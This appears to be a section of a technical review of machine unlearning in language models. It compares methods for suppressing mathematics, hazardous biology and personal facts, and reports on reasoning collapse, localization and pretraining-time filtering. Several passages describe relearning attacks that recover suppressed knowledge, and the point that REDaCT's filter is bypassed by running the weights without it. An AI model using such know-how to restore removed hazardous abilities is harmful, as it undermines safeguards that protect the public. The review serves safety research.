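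The first method adjusts individual neurons. To block mathematics and keep programming, the developer records the typical input to each neuron on mathematics problems (mean $\mu_f$, standard deviation $\sigma_f$) and on programming problems ($\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$). If a neuron later receives a value $v$ that looks more like mathematics, the method usually replaces it with

$$v'=\mu_r-\sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

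Adjusting a neuron moves its value into the range typical of programming and flips it to the other side of the average, so an unusually high value becomes an unusually low one. Adjusting up to 3% of the neurons suppressed much of the target skill with little effect on MMLU scores, though blocking mathematics also slightly reduced programming scores.

Abstention, in which the system returns an error message instead of answering, was more effective. To block mathematics, for example, the developer records the model's activations at the end of many mathematics problems and defines a box that extends a fixed number of standard deviations from their average in every dimension. The system abstains whenever a new request's activations fall inside the box. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box of between 15 and 20 standard deviations contained all the mathematics problems and none of the programming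 ones. For most of the skills tested, abstention cut performance on the targeted skill by over 80%, while performance on other skills and MMLU fell by less than 10%.

These figures are impressive, but the skills were easy to tell apart. A school word problem about apples looks very different from a request for a Python function, so the box may have captured the style of the question more than the use of arithmetic. A program that adds up an invoice also needs arithmetic, and blocking word problems wouldn't necessarily affect it. According to the study, separating a skill from another that depends closely on it would need a finer-grained analysis.

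An older method in the same comparison deletes the neurons that matter most to the unwanted skill. It removed mathematics while preserving programming, but when it was used to remove programming and preserve mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of its neurons. The researchers suspect that this happened because the two skills share neurons. In a small Gemma model, they found two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords and brackets but also responded to numbers.

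### Forgetting facts can cost a model its reasoning

Developers are more likely to face the opposite problem of accidentally damaging a model's reasoning while trying to remove hazardous facts. The risk is greatest for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because a small error early in the chain can spoil everything after it.

In *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (June 2025), Wang, Fan and colleagues tried to remove the WMDP knowledge from a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 14 billion, both of which had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They measured reasoning on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

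NPO, the method that lowers the probability of rejected answers, reduced the 14-billion-weight model's score to zero on all three. RMU did less harm, but the chain of thought often still contained hazardous information even when the final answer was now wrong. To fix this, Wang and colleagues also applied RMU's scrambling to the model's reasoning about hazardous text. Their full method, R²MU, adds a term that keeps the model's activations on worked mathematics problems close to their original values. The table compares the results. A reasoning trace counts as a leak if another language model judged that it gave relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one.

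| Model | Treatment | Traces that leak | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | None | 72% | 33% | 86% | 39% | 53% |
| | RMU | 20% | 26% | 86% | 36% | 46% |
| | RMU with scrambled reasoning | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| | R²MU | 1% | 33% | 84% | 40% | 46% |
| 14 billion weights | None | 86% | 53% | 94% | 50% | 73% |
| | RMU | 31% | 33% | 73% | 41% | 68% |
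| | RMU with scrambled reasoning | 1% | 7% | 26% | 18% | 68% |
| | R²MU | 0% | 50% | 91% | 48% | 68% |

With RMU alone, the larger model lost about a fifth of its MATH-500 accuracy, while the smaller one lost none. The content of the forget set seems to have mattered less than the choice of model. When Wang and colleagues used RMU on a collection of harmful requests instead of WMDP, the larger model's MATH-500 score fell to 72%, almost the same as with WMDP, and its AIME score fell to the same 33%. This suggests that RMU interfered with reasoning in general and not with a specific link between biology and math.

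Scrambling the smaller model's reasoning took all three reasoning scores to zero, but its MMLU score was the same, to the nearest point, as after RMU alone. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed a complete failure at mathematics. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Since the model scored zero, it had probably stopped giving usable answers at all, and its score is weak evidence of how much mathematics or science it still knew.

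Adding worked mathematics to the training restored most of the lost performance, which shows that a better retain set can prevent much of the harm. But with the protective term at a quarter of its final strength, the smaller model scored only 40% on MATH-500. The protection also extended to the science questions in GPQA, but the MMLU score stayed several points below the original.

### Why reasoning collapses into repetition

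R²MU did much worse in a later test. Maccoby and Wang (2026), in *REDaCT*, applied it to R-TOFU, a version of the fictitious-author benchmark with written-out reasoning. They made an 8-billion-weight model of the same kind forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. On 95% to 100% of questions about the forgotten authors, the model collapsed, repeating fragments of text without ever closing its chain of thought or giving an answer.

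The two results are compatible because the studies tested reasoning on different questions. Wang and colleagues tested mathematics, which R²MU had explicitly protected, while Maccoby and Wang asked about the material the model had to forget. But the damage extended beyond the forgotten authors, as a combined score for other authors, real writers and world facts fell from 0.787 to between 0.549 and 0.585.

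Other methods collapsed less often but left most of the facts in place. Their reported collapse rates need careful reading because they are percentages of only the answers that revealed nothing. For example, gradient ascent's 47% rate on the smallest forget set represents seven of the 15 answers that revealed nothing, out of 40 answers in total.

*GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that these failures occur because most unlearning methods teach the model what not to write but not what to write instead. Gradient ascent moved probability from the true fact mostly to alternatives and hardly at all to expressions of ignorance, so the model invented a different fact. Training on refusals changed the final answer but often left the preceding reasoning unchanged. With R²MU, the disturbance spread from the altered layers to the point where the model should finish reasoning and start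 its answer. An error there can stop the model from answering even if it would otherwise have reasoned correctly.

One remedy is to rewrite each unwanted chain of thought so that it reaches a natural admission of ignorance, then train the model to produce the rewritten version. This substantially reduced leaks and preserved reasoning better than the other methods tested. It gives the model a coherent way to avoid the topic, but the model may still have the underlying knowledge.

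Maccoby and Wang leave the weights unchanged. In their system, REDaCT, a small classifier reads the chain of thought sentence by sentence. When it detects a fact the model is meant to forget, the system cuts the text there, inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know, and lets the model continue. On direct questions, no final answer leaked a forgotten fact, no response collapsed, and the general score stayed within 0.016 of the original. On indirect questions about the smallest forget set, 7% of the responses collapsed. Responses took only 5.9% longer on questions about forgotten authors and 0.8% longer on others. But REDaCT is a filter on the model's output, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier.

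Models that handle images as well as text have similar problems. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that every weight-changing method they tested made the models' reasoning less sound, as judged by another model. R²MU often left a model repeating words such as "wait". Their own method steers activations while the model runs, leaving out the part of the steering that points along directions linked to step-by-step reasoning. When they removed this protection, along with the check that limited steering to relevant questions, accuracy on material the model should have kept fell from 54% to 34%. The drop suggests that the directions used for forgetting facts overlap with those used for reasoning, though losing the check may explain part of it.

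### Easy to damage, hard to single out

In some experiments, fine-tuning leaves a procedure mostly intact, but in others, an attempt to remove a few facts destroys a model's ability to do mathematics. The most likely explanation for these seemingly conflicting results is that many tasks share the steps of a procedure. A crude change to those steps damages all the tasks at once, and a change careful enough to spare the other tasks leaves most of the procedure in place.

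Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's ability to multiply but keep its ability to add. The model multiplies 347 by 26 by calculating 347 × 6 = 2,082 and 347 × 20 = 6,940, then adding the results to get 9,022. The training has to leave addition intact, so it can target only the two products and the way the model combines them. Even if it removed those completely, a model that reasons well could still add 26 copies of 347. Preventing that would mean damaging addition, which the model also needs for tasks such as totaling invoices and calculating dates.

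Long solutions also magnify small amounts of damage. If a solution has $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, without ever correcting a mistake, it reaches the right answer with probability

$$p^{\,n}$$

If unlearning lowers $p$ from 0.995 to 0.98, a one-step answer becomes only 1.5 percentage points less reliable, but a 40-step solution's chance of success falls from 82% to 45%. Real models can check their work, so this exaggerates the effect. Still, RMU's results on the 14-billion-weight model fit the pattern. The model lost 11% of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU, 22% of its accuracy on MATH-500 and 38% on AIME. However, a model that gets worse at anything may fail the harder problems first, and the smaller model's unchanged MATH-500 score fits the pattern less well.

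A model can lose a procedure even when nobody is trying to suppress it. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting their digits, and adding them while keeping only the last three digits of the sum. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed completely. Mixing in examples of the earlier tasks that the model itself had generated prevented the loss. The last task is nearly the same as the first, so shared steps alone didn't protect addition from new training. Marek and colleagues measured accuracy but not how much training the model would need to relearn the earlier tasks, so the old procedures may have survived under a wrapper like the one in the counting experiment.

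The shared-steps explanation is still an inference. It fits the pruning result, in which removing programming neurons ruined the whole model, and the overlap between forgetting and reasoning in the multimodal models. It fits less well with the small arithmetic model, which kept most of its addition after losing nearly all of its multiplication. Some of the collapse in reasoning models has a simpler cause. A model that can't end its chain of thought will fail at every task that needs one, regardless of which steps those tasks share.

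There is very little direct evidence on large models. The counting, story-writing and arithmetic experiments used models far smaller than those developers deploy. The tests on mathematics and programming used models of up to 70 billion weights but involved no fine-tuning. The studies of reasoning models fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion weights, but their aim was to remove facts and harmful responses, and the loss of reasoning was unintended. The only mathematical task in the random-answer experiments was MathQA, where accuracy started so low that it could hardly fall.

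Even papers that describe their target as a capability often test something else. *Where, What, and How to Forget* measures success with WMDP's multiple-choice questions. It checks for side effects with MMLU, three other question sets and a test of how well the model predicts encyclopedia text, none of which requires a long worked solution. Such checks could miss a large loss of mathematical ability, since the 8-billion-weight model that scored zero on mathematics lost only about seven points on MMLU.

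A direct test would fine-tune a large model to lose a procedure such as debugging, then evaluate it on unfamiliar programs and on other tasks that need careful reasoning. It would also compare how much training the model needs to relearn debugging with how much a similar model needs to learn it for the first time. None of these studies ran this test on a large model, and the comparison model alone would need its own pretraining run.

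## Where in the network are these abilities, and does location help to remove them?

Tasks that share the steps of a procedure probably also share parts of the network. Researchers have tried to find the parts responsible for particular abilities, partly in the hope that this would make the abilities easier to remove.

The two main hypotheses are that an ability is localized in a small set of weights or that it is distributed across the network. If it is localized, changing those weights should remove it and do little other harm, while changing the same number of weights elsewhere should barely affect it. If it is distributed, small changes should fail because other parts of the network can compensate, and a change large enough to remove the ability should harm the model's other abilities too.

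An ability can be more or less localized, and in more than one sense. It might depend on a few neurons or layers, or on a few directions, each of which is a weighted combination of many neurons' activations. An ability that depends on a few directions would look spread out to someone examining neurons one at a time, until they found those directions.

### Tracing facts to the middle layers

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total that passes from layer to layer.

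In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find which of these parts matter for a fact. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and recorded its activations. Then they ran the prompt again with random noise added to the representation of "Eiffel Tower", so the model could no longer tell what the sentence was about. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one recorded activation $h$, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back:

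$$\text{effect of } h = p(\text{Paris}\mid\text{noise},\,h\text{ restored})-p(\text{Paris}\mid\text{noise})$$

MLPs in the middle layers had a large effect, especially at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store facts, and found that editing just one of them could change a model's answer about a subject.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that they could also change a fact by editing weights outside its traced location, and that this location did not predict which layer would be best to edit. This was surprising because the purpose of locating a fact was to learn where to change it.

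An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome", in log-odds, is the sum of what each layer contributes:

$$z=\sum_l c_l$$

Layer 6 contributes 3.0 and the other layers together contribute 0.5, so $z=3.5$ and the model answers "Paris". Causal tracing would correctly pick out layer 6. But a developer could train layer 20 to contribute an extra −5.0 whenever the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. That would lower $z$ to −1.5 and the model would answer "Rome", even though layer 6 still contributed 3.0. Deleting layer 6's contribution would leave $z$ at 0.5 and the model would still answer "Paris", so layer 20 is the better place to edit if the only goal is to change the answer.

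Tracing therefore identifies the part that supplies a fact, but an edit can succeed in any part that can override it. After the edit to layer 20, layer 6 still supplies "Paris", so any retraining that weakens the edit's contribution will bring the old answer back. The counting models whose old procedure survived under a wrapper had the same problem. Real layers also affect one another, so their contributions don't simply add up, but supplying a fact is still different from overriding it.

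Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether location helps with unlearning. Several unlearning methods score each weight by how strongly it seems to affect the unwanted knowledge, then train only the highest-scoring weights. In controlled experiments, training those weights was not the only way to make a model forget the knowledge. Either location doesn't matter much, or the scores picked out the wrong weights. We can't tell which from an ordinary model, because nobody knows where it stores its facts.

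### Hitting the right weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by building models with facts in known places. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Ordinary text could update any weight, but text about a person could update only the weights assigned to that person's group. Afterward, they tried to make the models forget personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers, of people in three of the groups.

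They also gave every weight a score $s$ for how much unlearning had changed it, or how far it had reversed the earlier change, and calculated

$$\text{precision}=P(s_{\text{inside}}>s_{\text{outside}})$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forgotten groups' share has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method, a variant of NPO called SimNPO, reached only 0.515. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that could change only the right weights, so good suppression evidently doesn't require finding where the facts are.

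Location made more difference when the researchers tried to recover the forgotten addresses. They fine-tuned each model on other people's details, asked about each of 100 forgotten people 200 times, and counted a leak if the correct address appeared at least once. The method that used network locations leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's license numbers.

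This supports the idea that targeting the right weights makes forgetting last, but the setting was favourable because the researchers had put the facts in a known 15% of the eligible weights. A developer with an ordinary model doesn't know which weights store a given fact, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that such a model's memories may not be very localized.

Related evidence comes from facts that models learned in ordinary pretraining, such as which sport an athlete plays. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the MLP layers that look up a fact from later parts that extract it for the answer. Methods such as causal tracing, which look for parts with a strong effect on the output, can select either. If a developer edits only the extraction stage, the fact is still present in the model's activations, and someone may find another way to extract it. Editing the lookup layers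 made facts harder to relearn than editing the parts selected for their effect on the output, or training without any localization.

These results are compatible with the finding by Hase and colleagues because the two concern different standards of success. Edits at many locations can change an answer, but the change seems more likely to last if the edit targets the layers where the model looks up the fact. The researchers had to identify these layers by hand, using earlier work that had reverse-engineered this kind of recall, and no comparable work exists for most hazardous knowledge.

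### Hazardous knowledge has a centre and a long tail

*Where, What, and How to Forget* describes an automated search for such a map. Its method, LOCUS, targets the knowledge tested by WMDP. The researchers paired 128 hazardous questions with harmless ones on the same topic and in a similar form. For each part $l$ of the model, they swapped activations between the two questions and calculated a causal score:

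$$C_l=\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[s(x_h)-s(x_h;\,a_l^h\leftarrow a_l^b)\big]}_{\text{necessity}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[s(x_b;\,a_l^b\leftarrow a_l^h)-s(x_b)\big]}_{\text{sufficiency}}$$

Here $x_h$ is the hazardous question, $x_b$ is its harmless partner, and $a_l^h$ and $a_l^b$ are the activations they produce in part $l$. The score $s$ is the correct option's margin over the average of the other options in the model's output. The first term is large if replacing the hazardous activation greatly lowers this margin. The second is large if inserting that activation while the model processes the harmless question greatly raises it. The researchers set $\beta=1$, so both terms count equally.

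They applied the test first to whole layers, then to the attention and MLP parts of the best layers, and finally to individual weight matrices, which they call modules. In Qwen3-8B, the top 20% of modules carried about 58% of the total causal effect, and the top 40% carried about 79%. In Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4-mini, the top 20% carried 51% and 47%. The top 20% would carry only 20% if the effect were spread evenly, so the knowledge is concentrated. But in Qwen, the other 80% of modules still carried 42% of the effect, so targeting only the top 20% would miss a large share of it.

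LOCUS also looks for the directions that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones. Eight directions accounted for about 76% of the difference, and using more than 16 barely improved forgetting. To see how far these directions coincide with ones the model needs for other tasks, the researchers calculated

$$\Omega=\frac1r\lVert V_u^\top V_h\rVert_F^2=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\cos^2\theta_i$$

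where the columns of $V_h$ are the $r$ hazardous directions, the columns of $V_u$ are the useful ones, and $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets. The overlap is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if the hazardous directions lie entirely within the useful ones. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 across models and subjects.

The measured overlap is at least twelve times what random directions would give, although the study treats it as limited. The expected overlap for a random set is the number of useful directions divided by the number of dimensions. The study used at most 64 useful directions, and the relevant activations in Qwen have 4,096 dimensions, so chance would give 0.016 or less. Hazardous knowledge is still separable enough to attack selectively, despite this overlap with harmless abilities.

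LOCUS then suppresses the part of the hazardous directions that lies outside the useful ones and fine-tunes a small selection of weights in the chosen modules. WMDP accuracy in Qwen fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on five general tests. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered WMDP accuracy to a similar 39.8% but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Guessing would score 25%, so LOCUS removed about 63% of the above-chance accuracy.

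The effect of edit size does not fully fit either hypothesis. When 0.1% of the weights could change, WMDP accuracy was 53.7%. When 1% could change, it was 41.2%, and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. Going from 1% to 5% lowered WMDP accuracy by only another 2.4 points and lowered general performance by 4.3 points.

The main comparison makes it hard to tell how much of the advantage came from location, because LOCUS also changes fewer weights than the other methods and protects useful directions. The protection helped a little, raising the share of general performance kept from 94.8% to 95.7% at a WMDP accuracy of about 43%. Comparing LOCUS with an edit of the same size to randomly chosen modules, with the same protection, would isolate the effect of location.

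Models treated with LOCUS started at about 40% accuracy and relearned more slowly than those treated with the other methods, but their accuracy still rose substantially as retraining continued. One would expect this if the edit had disabled the parts of the network that contribute most to the ability but left intact the many parts that each contribute a little.

### Toxic language needs changes at several depths

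Some behaviours that developers want to remove are not concentrated in one part of the network. After finding that an objective designed to remove hazardous knowledge cut toxic language by only 2–3%, Atil and colleagues examined how models represent toxicity. They trained a separate linear probe at each of many layers of Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish toxic text from other text, then compared the directions the probes had learned. For most pairs of layers, the directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so a direction that identifies toxicity in one layer may identify it poorly in another. In the one layer they examined in detail, the probe relied on many dimensions, each contributing a little.

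Their own objective therefore uses a different direction for each layer:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb E_x\Big[\sum_{i\in I}\big(h^i(x)\cdot v^i\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $h^i(x)$ is the activation at layer $i$ for the last token of a toxic text $x$, and $v^i$ is the toxicity direction for that layer. The loss is zero when the activation has no component along that direction. Applying this loss to nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model, produced the 6–24% reduction in toxicity.

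The comparison with the 2–3% result doesn't prove that the number of layers was responsible, because the new objective also replaces a random target with a direction learned from toxic text. A further test on Llama, which varied the number of layers under the new objective, gives better evidence. Toxicity stayed close to its original level with one or two layers and fell further on average with three or more, although the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as their number. This result fits the distributed hypothesis better than any of the LOCUS results do.

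Toxicity is more a tendency than an ability, so it falls outside the four kinds compared here. A model needs the ability to recognize insults in order to avoid them, so removing that ability would be counterproductive. Still, the toxicity result suggests that the best place to intervene for one target may not suit another. The best place may also differ between models. The method that Atil and colleagues designed for hazardous knowledge gave the best balance of forgetting and general knowledge on three models, but scored zero on Llama 3.1 8B.

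### Calculation is fragile and logic is robust

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) compared abilities more directly, using an edit that didn't target any of them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they removed the parts of a model's weights that few texts depend on, then checked which abilities got worse.

They identified these parts by curvature, which measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. For a small step of size $\epsilon$ in direction $v$, starting from weights where the loss is about as low as it will go,

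$$L(\theta+\epsilon v)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\,v^\top Hv$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A memorized passage typically has very high curvature in a few directions, since a small change to the weights is enough to spoil an exact recitation. But those directions are different for each passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for a single text and zero for 99,999 others, while a second has a curvature of 1 for all of them. The averages are 0.01 and 1. Averaged over many texts, then, the directions used for memorization look flat, and those that many texts share look steep.

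The full matrix $H$ is far too large to calculate, so Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation. It splits each weight matrix $W$ into components, each linking an input direction $v_j$ to an output direction $u_i$, with an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Here $\mu_j$ reflects how strongly typical text activates the input direction, and $\lambda_i$ how sensitive the loss is to the output direction. They kept the steepest components until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest:

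$$W'=\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{kept}}(u_i^\top Wv_j)\,u_iv_j^\top$$

They edited the MLPs in only three layers of OLMo-2 7B and needed no forget set, although they used memorized passages to choose the layers and settings. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept on different kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning without numbers | 95–106% |
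| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation of memorized text | 3–16% |

Mathematics scored low even though logical reasoning survived well, and one example suggests why. When asked for the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found 20, 80 and 160, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. It could still plan the solution but had become worse at addition, so some parts of a learned procedure may break much more easily than others.

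On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the model's accuracy fell from 23.4% to 15.8%. These questions usually have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Measured from that baseline, the model kept about 43% of its above-chance accuracy. Its score on the computer science questions hardly changed.

The edited model answered questions about common relations, such as the largest city in a country, about as well as before, but it lost 78% of its accuracy on who runs a given company. This is some of the best evidence that rare facts are easier to remove than common knowledge, although the ranking of relations by frequency was approximate and came from a different model.

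The order in the table differs from the fine-tuning results. Performance on science questions was among the most resistant to fine-tuning on random answers, and some attempts to remove hazardous facts destroyed a model's reasoning. The curvature edit is designed to leave shared directions intact, so it preserves any ability that relies on them. Unlearning by fine-tuning does not protect shared directions, and they may be the easiest ones for it to change.

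Merullo and colleagues don't claim that their edit removes memories permanently, and they expect that further training could restore them. They also don't know why arithmetic relies on rarely used directions. The model may have memorized many sums, or it may have a precise method of calculation that few other tasks need. The edit would be a poor tool for removing only hazardous knowledge, because it selects for rarity and would be as likely to remove an obscure fact about a company as an obscure fact about a toxin.

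### Suppression that relies on shared representations

This suggests a third view, that the number of weights or layers matters less than what else depends on them. According to *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), most unlearning methods disturb representations that hazardous and harmless text share, which makes the methods damaging and their effects easy to reverse.

A simplified calculation shows why the two problems go together. Suppose each input to a weight matrix is the sum of a shared part $s$ and a part $e_i$ that is specific to one fact, with all of these at right angles to one another. A gradient step on fact $i$ changes the matrix by $\eta\,g\,(s+e_i)^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient at the matrix's output and $\eta$ is the step size. The effect on the output for that fact, and for an unrelated input $k$, is then

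$$\text{fact } i:\ \eta\,g\,(\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert e_i\rVert^2)\qquad\quad \text{input } k:\ \eta\,g\,\lVert s\rVert^2$$

If $\lVert s\rVert^2=9$ and $\lVert e_i\rVert^2=1$, the unrelated input is disturbed 90% as much as the target. Retraining the model on ordinary text then repairs the damage to ordinary inputs by reversing the change along $s$, which also undoes 90% of the suppression. The model can therefore recover the fact even if the retraining text doesn't contain it.

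If the developer first removes the shared part from the update, the change is $\eta\,g\,e_i^\top$. This has a tenth of the effect on the target, so the developer needs a step ten times as large. But it has no effect on the unrelated input, so retraining on ordinary text wouldn't reverse it. Retraining on other hazardous facts wouldn't reverse it either, as long as their specific parts are different. If the shared part is left in the update, that could explain why Deeb and Roger recovered suppressed facts by retraining on unrelated ones.

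RepSelect applies this idea to real models. Before each update, it removes the strongest common patterns in the gradients (their leading principal components), so the update mostly affects what is specific to the forget set. Sondej and colleagues tested it on hazardous biology and on abusive tendencies, in models from four families. The reduction in accuracy that remained after relearning was 4 to 50 times as large as with the strongest of five other methods, which included NPO and RMU. Such ratios can be large even when the absolute difference is small. If the other method's remaining reduction were half a percentage point, for example, one four times as large would be only two points. Still, the gain appeared in several kinds of model and for two very different targets.

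The explanation also fits the earlier finding that RMU mainly moves activations along the directions in which they already vary most, and it helps explain why searching for important weights often works poorly. In *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026), Xiao, Mo and colleagues argue that a single weight usually serves several functions. A weight can be very important to both the forget set and the retain set, so a high importance score on the forget set doesn't show that the weight is safe to change.

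An earlier study, *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), measured this sharing directly by calculating how mixed together a model's representations of the forget set and the retain set were. This is a different property from the variance within one task that weakly predicted forgetting under random answers. Every unlearning algorithm in the study did worse when the two sets were more mixed. But the study varied the mixing by choosing different examples to forget, and the examples in the more mixed sets may have been harder to forget for other reasons. A cleaner test would keep the examples the same and change the model.

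### Building the location in during pretraining

Developers who can't find where an ability is stored might be able to choose the location before training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) controls which weights can learn from which text. In one experiment with a model of 0.7 billion weights, the researchers chose 20 virology-related tokens and directed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons. Even after some retraining on virology text, the model's loss was 0.182 higher on the hazardous biology papers that accompany WMDP, compared with 0.032 on general educational text. The loss on the biology papers remained higher when the researchers left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the neurons had stored information about more than those tokens.

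Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (parallel units within the attention part) and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. The table shows how training differed between articles.

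| Articles | When the model processes the text | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights are active | Only the reserved weights |
| A random 10% of the others | Reserved weights are set to zero | Only the other weights |
| The remaining 90% of the others | All weights are active | All weights |

The first rule keeps biology out of the main network, and the second trains the main network to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The developer could also keep a copy from before this step to get two models from one training run, one with the dangerous knowledge for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

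The third rule matters because labels are never perfect. Some articles on medicine or chemistry contain biology that nobody has labelled. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialize, unlabelled biology tends to update them more than the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, the model ended up about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. This leakage shrank as they increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million weights.

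To test whether the biology was really gone, they retrained the Wikipedia model on a mixture of biology and other articles. The model needed 350 steps, or about 92 million biology tokens, to predict biology text as well as a model with no biology removed. A model treated with RMU needed only 50 steps, or 13 million tokens. Relearning after SGTM thus took about two-thirds as many biology tokens as the original training text contained (about 137 million). It also took as long as for a model trained without biology and its neighbouring subjects, a form of data filtering, so by this measure SGTM came close to removing the knowledge.

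The same technique allowed a cleaner test of whether shared representations make unlearning harder. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on the same Wikipedia text, varying the share of training steps that used SGTM from none to all. Three measures confirmed that the models' representations of biology were separate from everything else to different degrees. The researchers left the reserved weights in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model.

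With both RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the models with the most separate representations suffered about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge as the most mixed one at the same level of forgetting. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on the retain set, the damage was only about 1.3 times smaller, and the difference was within the margin of error. SGTM may have changed other properties of the models too, so Wybitul and colleagues can't attribute the whole effect to separation. But because the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of different forget sets.

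Shilov and colleagues estimate that SGTM slows the learning of general knowledge by 5–6%, which adds considerable expense to a large pretraining run. The developer also has to choose the target before training starts, so the method can't address a danger discovered in a finished model. And it can't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt.

The models were also far too small for benchmarks like WMDP to give useful results, so the only evidence is how well they predict text. It is unknown whether SGTM would prevent a large model from answering dangerous questions. Leakage fell as model size increased, which is encouraging, but the largest model in that comparison had 64 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the models that developers worry about.

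These experiments also don't cover procedures, such as debugging a program. Articles about biology are fairly easy to recognize, and most of their content appears in few other places, whereas debugging steps appear throughout ordinary code. SGTM trains the main network to handle all the harmless text without the reserved weights, so the main network would have to learn the debugging steps itself and would keep them after the reserved weights were deleted.

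## Does leaving material out of training work better than suppressing it afterwards?

SGTM reserves some weights for a dangerous subject before pretraining begins. Data filtering is a simpler early method, in which the developer removes unwanted material from the pretraining text.

Filtering also provides the natural baseline for judging suppression. Evaluators can judge whether an ability has been removed only by comparison with a model that never had it, and a model trained on filtered data is the closest anyone can build.

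A filtered model still learns something about the filtered subject, because filters miss some documents and the remaining text can teach part of an ability. Someone who has never opened a medical textbook can still learn from novels that a high fever is a bad sign. A low score on the filtered subject doesn't show how much the model learned from other text, or how quickly it could learn the rest.

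### Leaving out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, some with text about dangerous biology and some without. Their filter first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which another language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. A small classifier then selects which of the flagged documents to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

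They used the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens, and only for one of their two main filtered models. Everywhere else, they removed every document that the word list caught, 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. This crude filter must have removed plenty of harmless biology, but the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities.

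O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest option, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the evaluator presents each option separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on that version.

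Suppression worked as well as filtering when judged only by the models' answers. The suppression method was circuit breaking, which resembles RMU and trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Models trained this way scored lower than filtered models on the multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the harder version.

Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, over 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training.

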